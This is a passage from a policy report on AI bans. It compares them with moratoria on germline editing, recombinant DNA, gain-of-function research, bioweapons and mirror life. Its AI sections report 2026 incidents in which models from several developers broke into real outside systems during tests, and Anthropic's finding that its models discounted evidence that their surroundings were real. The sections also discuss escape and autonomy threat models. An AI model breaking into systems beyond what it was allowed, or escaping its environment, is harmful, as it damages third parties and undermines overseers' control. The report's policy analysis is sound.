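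Researchers have therefore looked for scaling laws that predict performance on particular tasks, with mixed results. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that results closely fit a linear trend in only 39% of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. By contrast, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that accuracy on several popular benchmarks rises predictably with the training budget.

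These findings are compatible if the trends hold only while developers keep their methods fixed. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that simple laws often work under controlled conditions, but that models trained with similar compute can perform very differently because later fine-tuning often brings out latent abilities. A forecast based on compute alone would miss the effect of this fine-tuning.

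*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that forecasts a model's scores from its earlier ones. Across 66 tasks, its forecasts of accuracy were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for a standard formula. A regulator could use it to stop a training run that is forecast to reach a dangerous score. But it needs scores from a run that has already begun, so it couldn't justify starting one. Its error on the task that matters could also be much larger than the average.

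Some of the apparent unpredictability comes from how people measure ability. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) reports that two 2022 papers found that the abilities of large models can't be predicted from small ones, and that later work attributed this to the choice of metric. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If it gets each step right half the time, it will complete the task about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per step it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time. Counting only completed tasks therefore makes steady progress on each step look like a sudden jump in ability.

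Measuring the steps would help Larkfield if it knew what they were. Breaking into a network also takes several steps, but there are many ways to do it, and the agent might find one that nobody thought to measure. The agent's abilities could also grow after training. According to Computer Weekly's report on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI capabilities improved over the past year partly because developers let models use more computing power before answering.

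Developers can thus usefully forecast scores on familiar tests, but the rule requires evidence that an ability will be absent. A strict regulator would have to refuse every general agent, and the rule would become a moratorium until the science improves. Miotti thinks it could, for example through better methods of working out what happens inside a model. A lenient regulator might accept a forecast that the danger was small, and the rule would then work much like ordinary licensing.

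### Systems that can break out

Larkfield could strengthen its case by cutting the agent off from the internet. The case would then depend on the agent staying cut off, so ControlAI's separate rule against systems that can escape their environment would become important. Here too, Miotti wants companies to prove that their systems comply.

In 2026, models from several developers got into real outside systems during tests. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the models' instructions described the exercise as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies'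 systems, CNN and The Indian Express reported.

Whether a system can break out depends on its enclosure as well as its skill. A model that is mediocre at hacking can escape from a badly built test environment, but even a superb one may be unable to leave a computer with no network connection. The same model could therefore be legal at one company and illegal at another. Anthropic's models arguably didn't break out, because their route to the internet was already open. ControlAI's brief partly deals with this by letting the regulator restrict access to outside networks as well as escapes.

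The British draft avoids the problem by targeting a model's ability to gain unauthorised access to computer systems on its own, wherever the model runs. But at least four leading developers now have models with some of this ability, so a strict ban would probably take their best models off the market, including for security teams that use them to find weaknesses before criminals do.

A ban on the act would leave these models legal and punish a company only if one of them entered a system without permission. Prosecutors could often prove this from computer logs. But the punishment would come after the break-in, which is too late if the model can do irreversible damage. Somebody also has to discover the break-in and report it. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation, said after the incidents that voluntary reports from AI companies had "proven insufficient". He called for mandatory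 reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents, and more information about how companies use their models internally.

The incidents also weaken any safety case based on what a model will do rather than what it can do. Anthropic concluded that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. A model that reliably refuses to attack a real company might still attack one if it treats the attack as part of an exercise.

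### Drawing the line at autonomy

More than a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, four researchers at that company proposed a limit based on how much control people keep. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, oppose building systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". They distinguish five levels:

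| Level | What the model decides | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | How the program runs |
| Router | Which of the available paths the program takes | What happens on each path |
| Tool call | Which tool to use and what information to give it | What the program does |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, and whether to continue | Which tools exist |
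| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Only the original request |

Mitchell and colleagues reviewed agent products and earlier research to see how autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. Greater autonomy can make an agent more useful, but it can also let an early mistake spread through all its later steps. The top level of autonomy adds a security risk, because an agent that writes and runs new code can get round its developers' limits in ways they didn't foresee. At the lower four levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for instance, block it from contacting outsiders.

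They also cite past nuclear false alarms. In 1980, computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and people discovered the mistake only by checking other warning systems.

The paper finds no clear benefit in full autonomy. It acknowledges the argument that AGI could help with problems such as hunger and climate change, but argues that people should keep some control over AGI too. It calls for clear levels of autonomy, reliable ways for people to override agents, and new methods to verify that agents stay within their limits, but it doesn't draft a law. The paper makes a better case for caution about autonomy in general than for a ban at exactly the fifth level, because it reviews possible harms without comparing accident rates at different levels.

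That level has also become harder to avoid. Many programmers now use agents that write and run code, which is the example of full autonomy in the paper's table. An agent confined to a secure test environment might still be legal, because it works within predefined constraints. But if it escapes, it becomes fully autonomous even though no one has changed the model.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues propose building systems that aren't agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals in the world. If a doctor asked it about a new drug, it would estimate the chance that the drug works but wouldn't order the ingredients or recruit patients. People could use it to speed up science, check the actions that AI agents propose, and build smarter AI more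 safely.

Even a system that only answers questions could learn to influence the world. Suppose its training rewards forecasts that come true. It predicts that a bank will fail, customers see the forecast and withdraw their money, and the bank fails. The training has rewarded the system for causing the failure. Bengio and his colleagues want to prevent this with a training objective that doesn't depend on interacting with the real world. They also suggest restricting the system to counterfactual questions, such as what would happen to the bank if nobody saw the forecast.

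Their proposed research programme conflicts with some of the bans. ControlAI's rule against AIs improving AIs would forbid using a Scientist AI to build a smarter one. Companies may also have little reason to switch. *Bounded AI might be viable*, an essay on a similar idea, says that a safer kind of AI would have to be valuable enough to make up for abandoning the usual kind. It predicts that companies will keep developing whatever abilities they think will be most profitable.

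### Turning a model into an agent

Mitchell and colleagues agree that agency is a matter of degree, and their table of five levels shows how easily people can add it. The levels describe the program around the model, so the same model could appear at all of them. A programmer can turn a tool-using model into a multi-step agent by adding a loop that repeatedly prompts the model for the next step until the job is done.

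Somebody could also use a Scientist AI to build a system that pursues a goal, even though the AI itself would still only answer questions. They could ask it which action would be most likely to make money, have a program carry out the answer, report the result to the AI and ask again.

*Turing Police*, a blog post about regulating AI according to its capabilities, extends this argument to small models. It suggests that Google DeepMind's Gemma 4, which can run on a smartphone, might come close to a much more powerful model with the right *harness*, the software that connects a model to tools and keeps it working. This is speculation, but a regulator couldn't tell whether it was true by testing the model alone.

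The argument is stronger against a ban on models than against a ban on running agents. A law could forbid anyone to run an agent that writes and executes code outside a secure environment, no matter who built the harness. Regulators could enforce such a law against companies that sell agents or run thousands of them, but would struggle to catch somebody running one at home.

ControlAI's application licences would partly close this gap by requiring approval from anyone who significantly increases a licensed model's abilities. But once people can download a model, they can add a harness without seeking approval. The developer's safety case would then have to cover harnesses that nobody has written yet, making it even harder to establish than the one Larkfield failed to make for its office agent.

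## How have the moratoria on human germline editing worked?

Scientists have mostly followed the rules against human germline editing (changing DNA in a way that descendants inherit) so far. They have had a practical tool for it since 2012, but only one scientist, He Jiankui in China, is publicly known to have used it to produce children, three in all. The law only partly explains this, because early editing methods also often damaged embryos and few couples had a medical reason to use them.

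### How an edit reaches the next generation

Doctors edit the DNA in some patients' blood and liver cells. These are somatic cells, which people do not pass on to their children, so a mistake can harm only that patient. Germline editing changes eggs, sperm, the cells that produce them, or an early embryo. An embryo grows by copying its first cell, so an edit made in a fertilised egg ends up throughout the body, including in the cells that later make eggs or sperm. People have two copies of most genes. If an edit changes one copy, each of the person's children has a one in two chance of inheriting it, and each grandchild a one in four chance. If it changes both copies, every child inherits it.

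The usual tool is CRISPR, in which a short piece of RNA guides a protein to a matching stretch of DNA and the protein cuts it. The cell repairs the cut but often loses or adds a few letters of the genetic code, which can disable the gene. Sometimes the protein cuts in the wrong place. It may also act after the embryo has begun to divide, so that only some cells carry the edit, which is called mosaicism. A clinic can test a few cells from an embryo but can't test them all without destroying it, so a good result doesn't prove that the edit worked in every cell.

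### The layers of prohibition

The main international prohibition is Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention, a 1997 Council of Europe treaty. It allows people to modify the human genome only for preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes, and only if the aim is not to change the genome of any descendants. Because the second condition concerns the aim, a cancer treatment that happens to alter a patient's sperm is still legal.

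The convention came into force in 1999 and binds only the countries that ratify it. Germany and the UK have not ratified it, though both ban heritable editing in their own laws, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *European Convention Continues to Ban Germline Editing*. Article 13 has no end date, but governments can revise it. A committee began to re-examine the article in November 2020 and concluded in June 2021 that the conditions for changing it "were not met" (Council of Europe (2021)).

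Scientists made their own rule in December 2015, the same year a Chinese team first reported editing human embryos. The American, British and Chinese science academies held a summit in Washington, and the organisers published their conclusions in the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015). They wanted laboratory research on embryos to continue, but said nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited one. They called any clinical use "irresponsible" until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed on the proposed use. The 2025 superintelligence statement has much the same two conditions. The organisers could not enforce any of this, and they wanted regular reviews as science and public opinion changed.

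The United States relies on a budget clause. A company that wants to test a new drug or biological product in people must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and may start after 30 days if the agency doesn't object. Since 2015, according to *The Wrong Way to Make Policy About Heritable Genome Modification* (Darnovsky, 2019), Congress has attached a rider to the agency's funding that blocks such applications for edited embryos. Under section 734 of the 2026 version, the U.S. Congress' *H.R. 5371*, the FDA may not spend money even on acknowledging an application for research that intentionally gives a human embryo a heritable modification. The law treats the application as not received, so the 30 days never start. Congress has not made germline editing itself a crime, and privately funded scientists can still edit embryos in the laboratory without the FDA's permission.

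A rider lasts only as long as the budget it belongs to. In 2019 Sanford Bishop, a House Democrat, left the rider out of a draft budget and then agreed to put it back. He had come to see it as a safeguard until the committees responsible for health policy dealt with the question, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019). Nita Lowey, who chaired the Appropriations Committee, complained that the rider amounted to a blanket denial "without the merit of the individual case", which is a fair description of any category ban.

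Seven years later, American policy still depends on the rider. The House kept it in the 2027 budget bill it passed on 4 June 2026, according to *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026). Until a full budget passes, a stopgap law funds the government. The committee text of that law carries over the conditions of the 2026 budget, including the rider (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027*). The stopgap expires on 11 December (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026), so Congress has to act again within days to keep the rider in force.

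The best count of national rules is in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020), which surveyed 106 countries and found relevant policies in 96. The table combines its figures with the breakdown in the Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*.

| Position of the 96 countries | Editing embryos to start a pregnancy | Editing embryos for laboratory research only |
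|---|---|---|
| Prohibit without exceptions | 70 | 19 |
| Prohibit with possible exceptions | 5 | 4 |
| Explicitly permit | 0 | 11 |
| No policy or no clear position | 21 | 62 |

The survey counted guidelines and codes of conduct as well as laws, so not all of the 75 prohibitions are criminal laws. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* cites an older survey of 39 countries, which counted 25 bans in legislation and four, including China's, in guidelines. Guidelines are easier to change and harder to enforce than legislation.

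### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui was a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. From 2017 he recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. His team used CRISPR on the couples' embryos to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. Two women became pregnant. One gave birth in October 2018 to twin girls, whom he called Lulu and Nana, and the other had a baby in 2019.

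The children had little to gain from the editing. Fertility clinics could already separate sperm from the virus, so the fathers could have had uninfected children without it. The team created new variants of the CCR5 gene that nobody had tested in a person, rather than reproducing the disabled variant that some people naturally have. According to the team's own data, one of the twins still had a working copy of the gene, which would leave her with little or no protection against HIV.

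Quite a few people knew about He Jiankui's project before it became public. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of the first pregnancy by email in April 2018 and replied that he disapproved. Scientists at Stanford also knew of the plans, and one of them later said he had tried to talk He out of them. Stanford investigated its staff and cleared them of misconduct. But nobody outside the project is known to have warned the Chinese authorities, and it wasn't obvious whom a foreign scientist should warn.

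A journalist at MIT Technology Review, not a regulator, discovered the experiment by finding an entry for the trial in a public Chinese registry. The magazine published the story on 25 November 2018, two days before the second international summit on genome editing opened in Hong Kong. The scientist had already recorded videos and briefed the Associated Press in preparation for announcing the births himself, and he presented the work at the summit on 28 November.

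Chinese officials then found that he had forged an ethics approval and had other people take blood tests in place of the fathers, because Chinese rules barred men with HIV from fertility treatment. Prosecutors had difficulty charging him for the editing itself. No Chinese law prohibited it, so they charged him with practising medicine without a licence, according to Soni (2024), in *Recent Developments in the Regulation of Heritable Human Genome Editing*. On 30 December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues got shorter sentences, one of them suspended.

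China closed the gap a year later by amending its criminal law. Since March 2021, implanting an edited human embryo in a person or an animal has been a crime if the circumstances are serious, punishable by up to seven years in prison in the worst cases. The new civil code also requires medical research on human genes and embryos to follow the law and ethical principles.

The case is poor evidence that authorities can detect violations. The team needed embryos, a fertility clinic, patients and several doctors, yet kept the project hidden from regulators for more than a year. The project became public because the scientist wanted recognition and registered his trial. A clinic that edited an embryo for a rich couple who wanted privacy would not seek recognition or register a trial, and the child would look like any other. Finding the edit would require sequencing the child's DNA, and probably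 the parents' too, with some idea of what to look for.

The evidence on deterrence is better, but it mostly comes from after the arrest. In 2018 a Chinese scientist who broke the guidelines might reasonably have expected an administrative penalty, and He Jiankui seems to have expected praise. Soni notes that many members of the public did applaud an attempt to reduce HIV infections. In June 2019 Denis Rebrikov, a molecular biologist in Moscow, announced that he also wanted to start a pregnancy with edited embryos. Russian law was unclear, but that October the health ministry called such work premature, and he isn't known to have gone ahead. This is only one case, but Rebrikov had the skill and had stated his intention publicly.

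### A moratorium or a list of criteria?

The scandal revived an argument about what kind of rule would work best. Most ethics bodies had previously opposed heritable editing for the time being. Few had gone as far as the American academies, which tentatively supported it under certain conditions in 2017, according to *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, a review of these bodies' statements. The organisers of the Hong Kong summit condemned the experiment but did not move much closer to a ban. They considered clinical trials too risky for the moment, but thought it was time to define a "responsible translational pathway" towards them, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*.

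In March 2019, the geneticist Eric Lander and 17 other scientists and ethicists, including the CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, called in Nature for a global moratorium. Countries would voluntarily promise to allow no clinical use of germline editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. The moratorium would not cover somatic editing, or laboratory research on embryos as long as nobody started a pregnancy. After the fixed period, any country could approve a particular use if it first gave public notice, discussed the plan with other countries for about two years, explained its reasons and established broad agreement among its own people. The group wanted something firmer than the earlier statements, partly because scientists who had known about the Chinese experiment had failed to stop it, but it did not want a permanent ban or a world body with a veto.

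Jennifer Doudna, who later shared a Nobel Prize with Charpentier for CRISPR, did not sign. She preferred strict rules, and objected that an indefinite moratorium would offer no path to responsible use. The proposed moratorium had a five-year term, so her objection was slightly unfair, though it was reasonable to doubt that the term would stay at five years. The American academies and Britain's Royal Society set up an international commission to write criteria. In September 2020, the commission concluded that nobody should attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists could reliably make precise changes without causing unwanted ones. It recommended limiting the first uses to serious diseases caused by a single gene, in couples with little or no other chance of having a healthy child related to both of them.

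With criteria, researchers know which experiments would settle the question, but people can also easily decide for themselves that they have met the criteria. He Jiankui published five ethical principles for embryo editing the week news of his own experiment broke, and apparently believed that his work satisfied them. The journal later retracted the article. His case seems a strong point in favour of a moratorium, although he also forged an ethics approval, so he might have ignored a moratorium too.

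Both sides agreed that nobody should attempt heritable editing yet. Governments never adopted the joint moratorium. If they had done so in 2019, its first term would have ended in 2024. Soni reports that a third summit, held in London in 2023, still found heritable editing unacceptable because nobody had established its safety or put adequate rules in place. A moratorium of this kind was therefore likely to last longer than first suggested, whichever side had won.

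### Why the line runs at pregnancy

Nearly all these rules allow scientists to edit an embryo but forbid them to put it in a womb. British law does both explicitly. A regulator licenses laboratories to edit embryos, which they must destroy within 14 days, and anyone who places an edited embryo in a woman can go to prison for up to ten years. Kathy Niakan's laboratory at Cambridge legally edits embryos with a newer method.

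A court can easily apply a line drawn at transfer to the womb, because it has to establish whether someone transferred an edited embryo to a particular patient on a particular day. It doesn't need to decide how dangerous the edit was or how much the scientist knew. If the line were drawn at the editing itself, the court would have to distinguish work meant to prepare for edited babies from research on miscarriage or early embryo development, which can use the same cells and tools.

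Pregnancy is also easier to monitor than laboratory work. Hundreds of laboratories can edit cells, but only a fertility clinic can readily turn an embryo into a pregnancy, and in many countries these clinics already need licences and keep records. A pregnancy then takes about nine months and involves midwives and doctors who have no part in the project. These chances to detect a violation help only if someone is checking, and the authorities in Shenzhen missed all of them in 2018.

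Limiting the ban to editing for pregnancy also made agreement easier. In the survey by Baylis and colleagues, 75 countries prohibited editing for pregnancy, but only 23 prohibited it in the laboratory and 11 expressly allowed it there. Scientists could support the ban without giving up their own work. If the 2015 summit had tried to stop embryo research as well, it would probably have lost the support of many of the people whose disapproval does much to enforce the rule.

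The drawback is that researchers can legally perfect every step except the last. In 2026 a team used base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands, on early human embryos. A newsletter from the Center for Genetics and Society (2026) reported that the edits did not seem to cause the "extensive damage" of earlier CRISPR experiments, though they still produced unintended changes and mosaicism. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) reported that the newer technique may make it possible to engineer embryos. This research will help anyone who later decides to break the rule, but supporters of the criteria see it as necessary before any safe use is possible.

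### Start-ups and a disputed guideline

Until 2025, the people who wanted to edit embryos for pregnancy were mostly individual scientists. That August, Cathy Tie, a biotech entrepreneur, became the first to announce a company to do this. She called it the Manhattan Project and told NPR (2025) that she wanted to do the work "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions". The company soon became Manhattan Genomics. By March 2026 it had closed and Tie was starting another company (*Embryo editing entrepreneur Cathy Tie closes one startup and begins another*).

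The new company, Origin Genomics in New York, is testing gene repair and wants to show that the benefits of editing disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks, according to *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026). Its work so far is legal. Tie hopes to get round the federal bar with state "Right to Try" laws, according to *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* (Center for Genetics and Society, 2026). This plan looks weak. Such laws usually apply to seriously ill patients, and it isn't obvious that an embryo is a patient. They also usually require that a treatment has already passed a first safety trial in people, and the rider blocks that trial.

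Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, wrote to the health secretary to make sure that another start-up, Preventive, was following the rules, according to AllSides' *Gene-Edited Humans Are Official Reality*. Cornyn praised gene therapy for patients and wanted to keep embryo editing separate from it.

On 27 May 2025, three gene-therapy industry organisations called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable human genome editing (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). ISCT (2025), one of the three, summarised their reasons as a lack of evidence that heritable editing is safe, few uses for it as other therapies improve, and no global agreement on the ethics. That November, after reports of commercial plans, the organisations repeated the call and rejected the claim that "the technology is ready" (ISCT, *Global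 Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025).

Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, also argued for a moratorium of at least ten years, and gave the lack of medical need as their first reason. These organisations have an interest in the outcome, because their members develop the competing treatments and a scandal over edited babies could damage the whole field. But their point about medical need is easy to check and largely right.

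South Africa briefly seemed to be the first country to allow heritable editing. Its health research ethics council issued new guidelines in May 2024 with a section on the practice, which few people noticed until The Conversation published *South Africa amended its research guidelines* that October. The council replied that heritable editing was still illegal and punishable by up to five years in prison, according to Daily Maverick's *Ethics changes notwithstanding, creating genetically modified babies is still illegal in SA* (2024).

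It was unclear whether South African law banned heritable editing. A section on cloning in the National Health Act prohibits manipulating genetic material to achieve "the reproduction of a human being". Soni explains that the act bans heritable editing if reproduction means having a child, but not if it means copying a person. Legal scholars who preferred the second reading had proposed that South Africa regulate the practice instead of banning it.

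The two sides argued in the country's medical journal through 2025. *In defence of South Africa’s National Health Research Ethics Council guidelines* (2025) answered critics who thought the guidelines permitted the birth of gene-edited children too early. By that August the council had withdrawn the disputed section, according to a letter from Ramsay, Pepper and colleagues, who were among the critics. In November 2026, participants in a national dialogue at the University of Pretoria were still discussing whether the country should allow heritable editing, and for what purposes.

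No country is known to have legalised the practice since Baylis and colleagues' survey, and no birth of an edited child has been confirmed since 2019.

### How much of the restraint came from the ban?

He Jiankui is the only person known to have violated the moratoria since CRISPR appeared, and his work produced three children, including twins. That is a good record for rules with so little enforcement, but there may be other cases, since nobody systematically looks for edited children. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Gene editing embryos* (2025) reports that he has said the twins are healthy but declined to answer more detailed questions, so outsiders can't properly judge how much harm even the known violation did.

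The record of the moratoria is less impressive because few people have wanted to break them. Couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already have a clinic test their embryos and transfer a healthy one. If both parents carry one faulty copy of the gene behind cystic fibrosis, on average three in four of their embryos will not have the disease, because it takes two faulty copies. Huntington's disease takes only one, but usually about half of an affected parent's embryos will still be free of it. Editing offers these couples little that testing doesn't, unless they produce very few embryos. It is the only way to have a healthy child related to both parents when every embryo is affected, for example because both parents have cystic fibrosis, but such couples are rare.

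Demand for germline editing may grow as medicine improves. KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* points out that patients treated with somatic editing can still pass on their mutations. For example, if a woman has been treated for sickle cell disease, all her eggs still carry the faulty gene. But if her partner has no faulty copies, all their children will be healthy carriers, and if he has one, testing can find the half of their embryos that are unaffected. The couple would have no healthy embryos only if he had the disease too.

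Technical risk also held people back. A clinic that sold a procedure known to damage embryos would have had sick children and faced lawsuits over them, whatever the law said about editing. Of the 106 countries in the survey, 31 had no clear prohibition, and nearly half of the world's countries were not surveyed. A company could have opened a clinic in a country without a clear prohibition, but none is known to have produced an edited child in one, which is hard to explain by national bans alone.

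Three-person IVF, a related technique, shows what can happen when these other obstacles are lower. Doctors combine the parents' DNA with a donor egg whose mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, are healthy. The American rider also blocks this technique, but clinics in countries without regulation now routinely offer it to foreign patients, according to a recent investigation by the medical news site STAT. Many promote it as a general fertility treatment, without evidence that it works as one, so they have far more potential customers than the few women with mitochondrial disease. The American ban seems to have moved the business abroad instead of ending it.

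Embryo editing has not moved abroad in that way, perhaps partly because many more countries forbid it, but it is also riskier and has had fewer customers. The ban probably did most to restrain people with something to lose. A university scientist who broke it would risk their career anywhere in the world and, since 2019, prison in China. American start-ups still do laboratory work and look for legal loopholes instead of going ahead, which is decent evidence that the rider constrains them. Over the whole period, though, technical risk and weak demand probably explain more of the restraint than the law does.

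Those two obstacles are getting smaller. Base editing appears to damage embryos less than the methods of 2018, and parents may want more than protection from disease. According to AllSides, some companies already offer to help parents choose embryos with a higher predicted IQ or greater height. Editing one or two genes would change such traits very little, because thousands of genetic differences influence them. But many more couples would be interested in editing for those traits than will ever need it to avoid cystic fibrosis.

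## What do other bans on research show, and how far do they carry over to AI?

Bans on research have lasted longest where few people badly wanted to do the forbidden work, as with germline editing. In 1974 biologists agreed to pause some very promising experiments, but they resumed most of them within seven months. The Soviet Union wanted biological weapons and secretly developed them for years after promising not to. Demand for advanced AI is also strong, so these two cases are more worrying precedents than germline editing.

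### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. For example, they can put a frog gene into a bacterium, which then copies the gene as it multiplies. In the early 1970s, some biologists feared that altered bacteria might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and his colleagues published an open letter in Science on 26 July 1974. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

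Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the recombinant DNA moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody could have checked every laboratory. However, academic scientists are rewarded for publishing, and an experiment they had to keep secret would have done little for their careers. An AI company, by contrast, can profit from a new method while keeping it secret.

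In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research with precautions that matched the risk. Riskier experiments would require more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) still advised against a few experiments, such as those with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as the feared accidents failed to occur. NIH (2026) did not propose replacing them until this August.

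Asilomar is good evidence that researchers can stop voluntarily, but ordinary safety regulation soon replaced the pause. That was possible because microbiologists already had decades of practice at containing germs. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence think nobody has comparable precautions for AI, so they would have to expect a longer pause.

### Gain-of-function research

In gain-of-function experiments, scientists alter a pathogen so that it spreads more easily or causes worse disease, usually to learn what might evolve in nature. After accidents with anthrax and bird flu at government laboratories, the U.S. Government (2014) paused new federal funding for experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. It asked privately funded scientists to pause such work voluntarily. Officials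 hoped to finish a new policy within a year, but the funding pause lasted until 19 December 2017, according to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017).

The pause had large gaps. It initially stopped 21 proposed studies, but the NIH's director told reporters that the agency later funded 10 of them through exemptions (Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*). Scientists could also do related work. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin-Madison used a method without live virus to look for mutations that help bird flu copy itself in mammalian cells. When the pause ended, he said he would propose testing how the mutations affected the virus itself, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*.

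A government panel then reviewed experiments that might create enhanced pandemic pathogens. It has considered only four projects, according to the US health department's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*. The panel approved two with changes and rejected the enhanced-pathogen parts of the others. Critics think officials interpreted the rules too narrowly. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), some say the pause should have covered an American-funded study of bat coronaviruses that involved the Wuhan Institute of Virology, but the NIH concluded that the study did not meet the criteria.

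President Trump's May 2025 order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), required a new suspension and gave officials 120 days to write a stricter policy. They finished it more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal funding for research likely to have any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen resistant to treatment, if the consequences for society could be serious. Researchers who unexpectedly get such a result must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. If they don't, they and their institution could lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Purely computational work is mostly exempt, and stopping all privately funded work would take a new law.

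The new policy's categories are very broad, which is the opposite of the old pause's problem. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in Science, forty projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall objects in the report that researchers cannot always predict an experiment's results, which is why they do it. A ban on AI capabilities would raise the same difficulty, because developers often discover capabilities only after training.

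### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and has no end date. Nearly 190 countries have promised not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. They may still keep dangerous germs for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", such as making vaccines. Whether a laboratory's work is legal can therefore depend on its intended use. The treaty does not explicitly ban research and provides for no routine inspections. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

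The Soviet Union helped negotiate the treaty and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth, but learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992, Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted that the programme had existed.

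Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The United States had abandoned its offensive programme in 1969 but could not convincingly prove it. An AI treaty without good verification could create the same suspicion even between countries that both obey it.

Most members of the Biological Weapons Convention are not known to have built biological weapons, so the treaty may well have helped make these weapons unacceptable. But the Soviet Union, which had a strong enough motive, hid a huge programme for about 17 years after the treaty took effect.

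### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life on Earth almost always uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the reversed forms. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might evade detection and multiply unchecked in people, animals and plants. In December 2024, 38 researchers warned against creating such organisms, according to Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024). Their technical report was almost 300 pages long, according to Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

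Some of the people behind the warning had wanted to create mirror life themselves. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that they included recipients of a $3 million American government grant, awarded in 2019, to build and "safely deploy" mirror cells. After a second meeting at Asilomar, in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers agreed that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Some of the signatories wrote in Think Global Health that they knew of no scientist still pursuing it, but they wanted binding rules anyway, because scientists' restraint would not stop somebody who meant harm.

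The American policy of July 2026 forbids federal funding for creating mirror organisms. According to Huxiu's translation, no government has passed a law against the research, and some scientists think a ban would be premature. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that mirror life might become possible in 10 to 30 years. The agreement is impressive but untested, because nobody has yet had to give up an organism they could make.

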